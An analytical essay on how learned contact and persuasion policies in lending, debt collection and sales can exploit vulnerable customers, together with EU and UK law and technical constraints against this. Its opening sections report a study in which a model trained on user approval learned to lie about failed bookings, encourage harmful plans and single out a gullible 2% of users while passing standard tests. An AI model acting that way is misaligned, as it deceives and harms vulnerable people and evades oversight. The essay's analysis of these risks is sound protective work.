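A model can learn through training to identify a vulnerable minority of users without being told to look for one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it to win approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations, sorted them by the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and updated the model to make the approved replies more likely. The update method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from single ratings, so users do not need to compare two replies.

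In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

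At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The gameable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. It still did so when the descriptions did not call those users gullible.

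The chatbot had to infer vulnerability from a few lines of text. A contact policy may have hundreds of data points on each customer, such as balances and past responses, so it could probably distinguish vulnerable customers from others at least as well.

Harm to a small share of users is easy to miss. If 2% of users receive harmful replies, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not reveal the harm either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

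Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each update. They tested four versions of this filter, which used a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best everywhere. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect.

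A contact system could fail in the same way. If a company blocks loan offers on the day of a declined payment, the policy may then earn the most reward by sending them the next morning.

The experiment used simulated users and conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harm. The model is old and small by today's standards, although the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The result depends mainly on the reward, so a more capable model alone would not remove the problem.

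A milder version of this problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode supports the general concern about training on approval, but the model did not treat a vulnerable minority differently.

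### What newer negotiation and sales systems optimise

Researchers have since trained a debt-collection agent with simulated people too. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, used 1,000 real conversations from a financial technology company to build 11,000 artificial debtors. Each has a financial history, a personality, a level of emotional resilience, and a degree of understanding of the law and of credit. The agent, DebtGPT, learns to prefer replies that lead to a higher total reward by the end of the conversation:

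$$R = w_{\text{aq}}\,R_{\text{aq}} + w_{\text{ie}}\,R_{\text{ie}}$$

$R_{\text{aq}}$ measures how favourable the repayment agreement is to the creditor. $R_{\text{ie}}$ is a language model's rating of the debtor's experience, based on qualities such as empathy, respect and transparency. The weights $w$ set the balance between the two terms.

The second term gives the agent a reason to be polite and clear, which a reward for money alone would not. But a debtor can have a pleasant conversation and still agree to pay more than she can afford. Yang and colleagues measured whether the simulated debtors could afford the agreements in the short and long term, but did not include those measures in the reward. However, a language model uses feasibility as a criterion when it shortlists possible replies during training.

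Yang and colleagues compared 16 language models as debt collectors and found that most conceded too much, recovering less of the creditor's money than the researchers thought they should. The agreements were usually affordable. With GPT-4o as the collector, 98% passed the short-term affordability test and 95% passed the long-term one. Further training may remove some leniency that benefits debtors.

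The detailed profiles make the simulation more realistic, but they give an agent differences to exploit. It could learn to press harder on debtors who misunderstand their legal position while staying courteous enough to keep its experience rating high. Comparing affordability between simulated debtors with good and poor legal knowledge would help detect this. The comparison would not establish whether the agent does this to real debtors, who may hide hardship or agree to a plan just to end the conversation.

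Sales calls raise a related question about when to stop. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, built an agent that reads the transcript of a live call and can only wait or advise the salesperson to quit. It aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} w_t + q_\tau\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the moment it quits or the call ends, $w_t$ accounts for the cost of the salesperson's time, and $q_\tau$ is the profit if the call produces a sale. Suppose a minute of the salesperson's time costs €1, a sale earns €60, and the call is likely to last two more minutes. Continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of a sale is above 2/60, or about 3.3%. The lender in the first example faced the same kind of problem, except that it was choosing when to start.

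Manzoor and colleagues studied 11,627 sales calls from a European telecoms company. They worked out when it would have been best to end each call and trained a language model to imitate those decisions. On calls not used for training, a cautious version would have cut total call time by 36% and kept 130 of 132 sales. A version that could end calls after only 30 seconds would have cut time by 54%. If staff used the time saved for new calls, expected sales would rise by up to 37%.

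The agent's narrow choice of actions offers customers some protection. The agent cannot tell a salesperson who has decided to end a call to keep going, so it cannot learn to wear down a reluctant customer. Many people who don't want the product would also get a shorter call. But the objective counts only the company's time and sales, not whether buyers benefited from the product, and the company would use the saved time to phone more people.

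### Debt collectors in China

Field experiments with borrowers show how much the caller can matter. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to collect overdue payments. Their data covered more than 22 million cases that entered collection between April 2021 and the end of November 2022.

The lender ran a randomised experiment on borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and owed more than 300 yuan (about $42) in principal. It assigned half of them to human callers throughout. AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and humans took over on the sixth. Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, discounting later payments slightly:

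| Days after the due date | Shortfall in the group that AI called first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percentage points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Human callers made up most of the difference within days, but a small gap remained a year later. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss later monthly payments.

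A second comparison used the lender's rule for small debts. AI permanently handled nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan, while humans took over larger ones by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below the threshold with those just above it, since borrowers in the two groups should otherwise be similar. The AI's shortfall reached 9 points after about a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

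Part of the human advantage came from promises. On the first answered call, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to pay that day. Human callers also put more pressure on borrowers through other people. Before April 2022, they were much more likely than the AI to phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, by the fourth day. After the lender stopped making these calls before the fifth day, the AI's shortfall through day four was 9.4 points, down from 13.3.

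The experiment measured money collected, and collecting more is not necessarily better for borrowers. Some who paid may have avoided late fees and a damaged credit record, while others may have borrowed from relatives or gone without something they needed. These cases cannot be told apart from the lender's records of loans, calls and repayments. Borrowers' feelings about the caller can also differ from their willingness to pay. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze and colleagues, 2026) reports that human contact evokes more empathy than AI contact but also stronger feelings of stigma.

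### Donations, debates and message length

Newer language models, by contrast, have been more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom had won world championships. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen and prepared for the topics and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

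The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same neutral group.

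Much of the AI's advantage in the policy debates seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

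A cap on contacts does not limit how many claims a customer reads. If a company's one permitted text starts a conversation with a language model, the customer could read dozens of claims that evening while the log records one outgoing contact. A limit on the length and speed of replies would be easy to enforce in software. The experiment suggests that such a limit could remove the AI's advantage over expert humans but not its persuasive effect, since the slowed AI still changed people's minds.

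The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months later. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This is only partly reassuring for commercial contact, because a customer can sign a two-year loan during a ten-minute conversation and still be paying it long after the persuasion has worn off.

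### Why the two results differ

The Chinese calls and the British donations differ in nearly every respect that might matter:

| | Debt collection calls | Donation conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Debts from April 2021 to November 2022 | Between October 2025 and May 2026 |
| AI system | Scripted voice software that sorted replies into seven categories | Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model |
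| Request | Pay an overdue debt | Give away part of a £1 bonus |
| Did people know it was AI? | The synthetic voice was easy to recognise | The researchers did not tell them |
| Length | 28 seconds on average for the first answered call | 10 minutes at the median |
| Participants | Borrowers who had fallen behind | Paid volunteers in online studies |

The model probably accounts for much of the shortfall. The lender's software ended a call with stock phrases if it could not classify the borrower's answer. An upgrade in late 2021 raised collections through the fifth day by 3 percentage points, although human callers then collected less from the harder cases that remained. The voice agents that Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues describe now use large language models, so the size of the 2021–22 shortfall is weak evidence of how they would perform.

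But a better model may not close the whole gap, because breaking a promise to a machine may feel less wrong than breaking one to a person, however well the machine speaks. The task and disclosure may also matter. In an older study cited by Choi and colleagues, AI callers matched proficient human callers at selling an attractive loan renewal, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were AI. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling written messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. A company therefore can't assume that the donation result applies to its collection calls, or that disclosure alone will protect customers in a text conversation.

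### Overdraft alerts that arrived in time to act

The strongest evidence that well-timed contact can help people comes from trials at two large banks in the UK. *Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) tested text alerts on more than a million of their customers between November 2017 and April 2018. The study was for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Some customers received a "just-in-time" alert when they had gone into an unarranged overdraft or when a payment was about to fail. They could still avoid the charge by moving money before a cut-off time that day.

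These alerts reduced the relevant charges by 13% to 18%, or £0.39 to £0.46 per customer per month, averaged over everyone in the trial, including those who paid no charges. Alerts about using an arranged overdraft reduced those charges by 3% to 8%. A later analysis, *Sending Out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), put the reductions at 17% to 19% and 4% to 8% respectively, and estimated that the alerts would save customers £170 million to £240 million a year across the market.

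Adams and colleagues found no convincing evidence that alerting customers to a low balance before it reached zero reduced charges. The customers who were sent these early alerts also received the just-in-time alerts that regulators had made compulsory, so the result shows only that an extra, earlier message added little. *Message received?* (Hunt, Kelly and Garavito, 2015) found that annual summaries of account charges had no effect.

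Automatic enrolment was itself a nudge, since customers could opt out. Only 3% to 8% of customers had signed up for any alerts by early 2015. In a survey, customers broadly supported the policy and did not find the alerts annoying. Many had avoided overdrafts by using savings or cutting non-essential spending. Some had turned to informal credit, so the fall in charges may slightly overstate the benefit of the alerts.

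An account that has just run out of money can trigger either an overdraft alert or the harmful loan offer in the first example. The alert helps because it gives the customer a cheap way to avoid charges and time to use it. The FCA's trials also measured the charges customers paid, whereas a policy trained on responses would have been rewarded for clicks.

A bank's contact policy might never learn to send such alerts. At the savings Adams and colleagues found, a million customers would avoid about £5 million in charges a year, which the bank would lose as revenue. If the reward is the bank's revenue, the policy will learn not to send messages when they would help customers most. The regulators' requirement to send the alerts corrects this, which contact caps cannot do because they don't require the bank to send anything.

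### Direct evidence on timing

Most persuasion experiments vary the message but not the timing, whereas a contact policy often chooses when and through which channel to send messages that staff have already approved. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had all agreed to a paid conversation during set hours. Their responses show how persuasive a conversation can be once it starts, but not how much more persuasive it would be on the evening after a financial shock.

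The overdraft trials and two further results from China bear on timing. Choi and colleagues found that borrowers first called at a weekend repaid 1.5 percentage points less that day than those first called on a weekday. The difference was no longer significant after a few days. The two groups should have been similar because due dates fall on the same day of each month.

Borrowers also repaid more when callers left less time between calls. The lender assigned borrowers to human callers at random, and some callers habitually left shorter gaps. Borrowers assigned to the quickest third of callers had 11 minutes less between calls than those assigned to the slowest third, and had repaid 1.4 percentage points more on the first day of calling. Making more calls in a day had no reliable effect. The quicker callers may have differed in other ways, so the shorter gaps may not explain the whole difference.

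A policy trained on such records might learn to call again within minutes, so an American collector has another reason to include a minimum gap between calls in its mask.

There is some evidence on the other choices a contact policy makes. Choi and colleagues cite research that found phone calls from bank staff more effective than letters, and another study in which repayment was higher when an algorithm, rather than collection officers, chose whom to call. The Australian gambling trial compared marketing with no marketing and did not test different contact times. None of these experiments let a learning system choose the moment of contact and then measured whether people were better off.

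A lender could test this by randomly assigning customers to receive an offer either on the evening after a shock or three days later. Suppose 8% accept on the first evening and 3% after the delay. About 330 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. Now suppose the five extra borrowers per 100 customers each become 10 percentage points more likely to miss a later payment. If 10% of customers would have missed one anyway, the rate in the first group rises only to 10.5%, and detecting that increase would take about 59,000 customers in each group. A few hundred customers could therefore be enough for the policy to learn that shocks raise responses, long before the lender had enough data to see the harm.

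## Legal standards on manipulation and harm, and attempts to turn them into constraints

A lender's policy could hold each customer's weekly loan offer until the evening of a financial shock without breaking any rule on consent, hours or frequency. The lender may still be breaking the law, because the European Union and the United Kingdom also restrict how companies may influence people and what harm they may cause, regardless of how many messages they send. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests.

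All of these are open standards. Suppose the lender's staff rewarded the policy only for accepted loans, and it learned by itself to send offers after a declined payment. The offers are accurate, but many borrowers end up worse off than if they had waited a few days.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published the same month, divide each ban into four conditions. A ban applies only if all four hold and there is a plausible causal link between them.

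| Condition | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) | The lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A company markets, supplies or uses an AI system | The same | Met, if the learned policy counts as an AI system |
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Arguable for manipulation; depends on the customer for exploitation |
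| Effect | It materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing an informed decision, so that the person decides differently | It materially distorts behaviour | Needs a comparison with offers sent at other times |
| Harm | It causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | The same | Depends on the size of the loss |

The European Commission interprets the ban to cover systems that learn manipulation without anyone intending it, and mentions reinforcement learning as one way this can happen. The ban could therefore apply to a lender that planned no manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. The Commission also counts techniques that exploit "situational factors" as manipulative. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company took suitable precautions, but the lender would struggle to call its timing incidental, since the timing is what produces the extra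 loans.

The lender could also cite *Recital 29* of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which says that common and legitimate advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. The recital also cautions against assuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside the system, as a car repair does. However, the guidelines excuse a company only for outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee or control. A lender whose policy sends offers in response to declined payments would struggle to argue that the effect of a declined payment was unforeseeable.

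Proving the effect and the harm would be harder. A randomised test could show that the timing changed some decisions, but not that it impaired anyone's judgement.

The harm must also be material and significant for the individual. A policy that costs 100,000 borrowers £50 each, or £5 million in total, might still fall outside both bans, although the guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant. The harm from a loan that leads to repeated unaffordable renewals would qualify more easily, because it also matters under the guidelines whether harm accumulates and whether it can be reversed.

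The ban on exploitation does not require proof of an impaired decision, but it protects fewer people. The guidelines accept that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation, but exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. By the same reasoning, needing a car repair probably would not count either. The lender is therefore most at risk of breaching the ban when the customer is already deep in debt. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial difficulty.

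The Commission does not automatically treat unintended bias against poorer people as exploitation, but it does if the company knows about unlawful discrimination and the likely significant harm and fails to correct it. An audit that reveals such discrimination and harm can therefore oblige the lender to act. Avoiding audits is a poor defence, since what the company could have foreseen also counts under the guidelines. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites their severity as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

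### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and its proposed replacement

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies whether or not a company uses AI, and it does not require proof of significant harm. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. If the practice mainly affects an identifiable group made vulnerable by infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could foresee this, the test uses the average member of that group instead.

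A practice is also unfair if it is aggressive, meaning that it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and leads her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure. In judging whether a practice is aggressive, authorities consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware" and which is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

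For the lender, an authority would first ask whether an honest and careful lender would time credit advertising this way, and would then have to show only that the timing was likely to affect consumers' decisions. In the 2024 Compass Banca case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. Aggressive selling would be harder to prove, because a single polite offer may apply no pressure and it is uncertain whether a lender is "aware" of a misfortune recorded only as a declined payment in its database.

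The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the directive but carry over its general test, its rules on aggressive practices and its list of banned practices. As of 4 December, the proposal still has to pass through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so the directive remains in force. The new rules would apply twelve months after the regulation enters into force.

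The proposal would extend the definition of vulnerability to "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair judgement, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would be enough that the trader could have foreseen the vulnerability. An authority could then judge the loan offer by its likely effect on someone whose payment had just failed, without proving that any employee knew about the failure.

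More specific rules would help less. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Consults On Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission's review of consumer law identified advertising that exploits financial difficulties or negative mental states as a problem. The preferred option in the impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposed article on advertising. That article would ban advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data such as health. It would stop a lender from using a profile that reveals depression, but it would not cover a declined card payment, which is not legally sensitive data.

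### The UK's Consumer Duty

The FCA's Consumer Duty has applied to financial products on sale in the UK since July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In particular, they must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, fair value, customers' understanding and customer support.

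To find a breach, the FCA would ask whether the lender knew, or should have known, that offers sent after a shock would leave customers worse off, and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent this. It would not have to prove that the lender manipulated anyone or that the harm was significant in the AI Act's sense. The FCA's examples of bad faith include exploiting people's emotions or behavioural biases to create demand for a product. Its definition of a vulnerable customer covers life events and low financial resilience, so it can include someone who has emptied their account to pay for a car repair.

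The Consumer Duty therefore fits the case best of the three standards. It also requires firms to monitor outcomes for different groups of customers, including vulnerable ones, and to act when a group does worse. But it doesn't require them to prevent all harm. It doesn't specify how many extra missed payments would make the lender's timing unlawful, so a programmer still has no threshold to encode.

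### Why none of this can become a mask directly

An action mask has to permit or block a message before it is sent, but any harm from a loan may not become clear until the customer misses a rent payment three months later.

Even then, the missed payment does not prove that the offer harmed her. Write $Y_i(1)$ for whether customer $i$ misses a later payment if she receives the offer that evening, and $Y_i(0)$ for whether she misses it otherwise, with 1 for a missed payment and 0 for none. The effect of the offer on her is

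$$Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$$

The lender observes only one of the two terms. If the customer received the offer and missed her rent, nobody knows whether she would have missed it without the offer.

The evidence may also be a pattern across customers. In the earlier example, shocks occurred on 5% of days, but the policy sent about 30% of its offers on those days. The offers could all have the same wording and permitted sending times, so an auditor could read every one without finding a fault. Comparing the sending dates with declined payments would quickly reveal the pattern.

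Once staff know the pattern, they can add a mask entry to block it, such as one that prohibits loan offers for three days after a declined payment. Because this hard constraint applies to a proxy for harm, it will block some offers that would have helped, and the policy may make the offer on the fourth day instead.

### Harm as a cost

A lender can instead count signs of harm in a constrained MDP and require the expected total to stay below a limit. It might count each complaint or missed rent payment as 1 and use a Lagrangian method to set the penalty for each.

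But a raw count includes harm that would have happened without the offer. Suppose customers with unstable incomes miss their rent 10% of the time, with or without an offer. Customers with stable incomes miss it 2% of the time without an offer and 5% with one. Under a limit on the raw count, the policy will mostly stop contacting the first group, although offers add no harm there and add 3 percentage points in the second. The limit would also discourage a payment holiday that cut missed payments in the first group from 10% to 6%, because 6% is still above the second group's 5%. To limit only added harm, the lender has to estimate what happens without contact, preferably by choosing at random whom to contact.

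Missed payments also come well after the offer. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, one that occurs twelve weeks later counts for only 28% of its full weight. The lender can discount missed payments more slowly than revenue, but it still has to wait for the data. It may never see a missed rent payment if the customer pays her rent from another bank.

Complaints arrive sooner, but some customers are more likely to complain than others. If confident customers complain ten times as often as customers in distress, the policy can cut complaints by sending fewer offers to the confident ones.

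There is little direct evidence that such costs work in contact systems. Even a well-measured cost would be a soft constraint, so a few people could still bear most of the harm.

### Paying only for outcomes that customers endorse later

Another approach is to withhold the reward until the customer has had time to regret the decision. The lender could give the policy a reward of 1 for a loan only if the borrower says 60 days later that they would take it again. The policy would then get no reward for a loan that the borrower accepted in a panic and regretted within a week.

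Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *RLHS* using chatbots that advised people on purchases. They trained the chatbots on simulated feedback given after the user had learned how the purchase turned out. In a study with human users, these chatbots helped people reach their goals better than chatbots trained on immediate feedback. This supports delaying the reward, but the study did not cover loans or the timing of messages.

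Customers can also endorse a harmful decision. A borrower who paid £50 too much may be satisfied because she never saw the cheaper loan. The lender could show her the alternatives before asking whether she is satisfied, though it has little commercial reason to do so.

Many borrowers will not answer the survey. If the lender ignores missing answers, the people in the worst trouble may disappear from the training data. If it treats silence as a refusal, the policy will favour customers who answer surveys. The policy can also learn which customers approve of almost anything, and these may include the people who are easiest to persuade.

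### Removing the signs of vulnerability

A lender might delete the data fields that reveal distress, such as a hardship flag or a record of declined payments, so that the policy cannot react to them. This takes little work, and an engineer can easily check that the network does not receive the deleted fields.

A low balance can still reveal a shock. Suppose 60% of customers whose balance falls below £20 overnight have just had a shock. With response rates of 8% after a shock and 2% otherwise, customers with low balances respond at an average rate of

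$$0.6\times 8\% + 0.4\times 2\% = 5.6\%$$

A policy given only the balance still has a strong incentive to target them. Removing the balance too may leave log-ins, spending or the timing of wages as inputs.

The Commission's guidelines warn about targeting people by postcode when it is a close proxy for a protected characteristic, but they exclude broad variables such as phone model from this warning, even if these generally reflect income. A learned policy can combine dozens of such variables, and the combination may identify people in difficulty more accurately than a postcode would.

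Protecting vulnerable customers may also require the deleted data. The mask cannot block offers after a declined payment without a record of declined payments, and auditors cannot compare harm between groups they cannot identify. It is better to give these data to the mask and the auditors but not to the part of the policy that ranks offers. Staff then have to watch for leaks, since the sudden absence of loan offers from the permitted list shows that a payment failed.

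The proposed Digital Fairness Act would give companies a reason not to check whether customers are vulnerable. It would restrict harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows with "reasonable certainty" that a customer is vulnerable, but would not oblige the trader to process extra data to find out. A lender that never classified its customers could more easily claim it didn't know, although the general unfairness test would still depend on what it could have foreseen.

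### Staying close to a reviewed policy

A company can also have people review a simple baseline policy and forbid the learned policy to depart far from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. Write $\pi_0$ for the reviewed policy. The limit is often an average over states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right]\le \varepsilon$$

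Suppose the reviewed policy offers each customer a loan with a probability of one in seven every day, whatever her circumstances. The learned policy does the same, except that it raises the probability to 90% when one of the most vulnerable 2% of customers has a shock. The divergence on those occasions is about 1.44. If shocks occur on 5% of days, the average across all customers and days is 0.02 × 0.05 × 1.44, or about 0.0014, so the policy easily meets a limit of 0.01.

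In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the training method compared each reply with the original model's behaviour to discourage large departures, but the model still learned to treat 2% of users differently.

A separate limit in every state works better. The company could require

$$\pi(\text{offer}\mid s)\le 2\,\pi_0(\text{offer}\mid s)\quad\text{for every } s$$

In the example, the chance of an offer on the evening of a shock could then rise to at most two in seven. Software can enforce this limit by capping the probability before drawing the action. Because the cap is twice the reviewed policy's probability, the learned policy cannot make an offer where the reviewed policy never does.

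The cap limits how far the learned policy can exploit a situation without requiring anyone to define manipulation. It also limits helpful changes. If the reviewed policy rarely sends overdraft alerts, the learned policy cannot send many more unless staff apply the cap only to loan offers. Because the cap is relative to the reviewed policy, it does not remove harm that policy already causes. If the reviewed policy harms people by offering expensive loans to everyone, the learned policy may offer them up to twice as often in the states where they do the most harm.

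### Penalties for changing what people want

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines systems that raise their reward by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. For example, a video site might gradually shift a user's taste towards whatever keeps people watching longest.

Their method first trains a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new policy. Designers then define "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without the system's influence. Finally, they penalise the policy for leading users away from these. In simplified form, the reward becomes

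$$r_t-\beta\,D\big(u_t^{\pi},\,u_t^{0}\big)$$

where $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's estimated preferences under the policy, $u_t^{0}$ is what they would be under safe shifts, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\beta$ sets the price. In simulations, recommenders trained with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

This approach addresses the missing comparison directly, because the model has to estimate what the user would have wanted otherwise. But a company observes only clicks and purchases, not preferences, so errors in the model carry over into the penalty. Someone must also decide which preference changes are safe, since a customer's preferences also change when she learns to compare interest rates.

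It would also miss the main harm in the lender's case. The car repair made the customer want a loan, and the policy only waited for it. Her estimated preferences that evening would be nearly the same with or without the policy, so the penalty would be close to zero. The method suits a different risk, which is that months of offers lead customers to treat borrowing as a normal way to pay for groceries.

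### Holdout groups and the harm they can miss

None of these substitutes shows whether the policy harms people. To find out, the lender needs a randomly chosen holdout group that receives no offers from the policy. Comparing missed payments in the two groups measures the overall effect of the offers. To isolate the effect of timing, the lender also needs a group that receives the same number of offers on random days.

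The difficulty is the number of customers required. To compare two rates of harm, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

customers. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. If harm rises from 1.0% to 1.2%,

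$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.0099+0.011856)}{0.002^2}\approx 42{,}700$$

so the lender needs roughly 43,000 customers in each group. The holdout can be smaller if the other group is larger. With nine contacted customers for every one left alone, about 22,000 in the holdout and 198,000 outside it would be enough.

A smaller test can miss an increase in harm. Suppose the lender has 5,000 customers in each group and finds a harm rate of 1.0% in both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference reaches about 0.4 percentage points, so harm could have risen from 1.0% to nearly 1.4%. A better rule would let the policy continue only if the upper end of the interval is below a limit set in advance. The lender would then have to show that harm is low, and could not benefit from a test too small to detect it.

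An overall average can also hide who is harmed. A rise from 1.0% to 1.2% could mean slightly more harm for everyone, or a rise from 1% to 11% for 2% of customers and no change for the rest. If the lender knows who belongs to that 2%, a randomized trial would need only about 85 of them in each group to detect such a large rise, although the formula is rough for so few cases. A trial with about 4,250 customers per group would include that many, which is a tenth of the number needed without the subgroup data. This is a strong argument for letting auditors hold information about vulnerability.

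A modest harm to the same customers is much harder to detect. If harm rises from 1.0% to 1.2% only among the vulnerable 2%, the lender needs 42,700 vulnerable customers in each group, or more than two million customers per group. Without subgroup data, the lender would have to detect a rise of just 0.004 percentage points in the overall rate, for which the formula gives about 97 million customers per group. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms, on average in one of every twenty subgroups where no harm exists. If the lender tests twenty subgroups and uses a stricter threshold to correct for this, the number of subgroup members needed per group rises from about 43,000 to 81,000.

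### Bans on particular uses, or duties about outcomes

Consumer and digital rights groups want firmer limits on what companies may do with personal data. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, warns in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that companies can use profiles with labels such as "fragile senior" to target individual weaknesses. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the Commission's proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users.

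A ban is practical for a learned policy because engineers can write "no credit advertising triggered by a failed payment" into a mask, and auditors can test it. Nobody has to prove that the lender intended to exploit customers, or wait until enough of them have missed their rent to show harm. But the ban has to specify both the type of data and the purpose it is used for, because a ban on all uses of failed payments would also stop the overdraft alerts that saved customers money.

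The case for outcome duties is that a learned policy will exploit whatever a ban leaves open. If the mask blocks offers for three days, an offer on the fourth may comply with the ban but still breach a duty to avoid foreseeable harm. Regulators can also apply the duty to methods that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would make bans somewhat more adaptable by letting the Commission add deceptive interface designs to a blacklist without new legislation, though the timing of a message may not count as interface design. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) question whether the proposal as a whole can protect consumers effectively.

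This flexibility leaves firms uncertain. A lender cannot know in advance whether the FCA would accept a rise of 0.1 points in missed payments, or how quickly the FCA would expect the lender to notice it. A cautious firm may stop sending useful offers, while a less careful one may keep sending harmful ones until the regulator objects.

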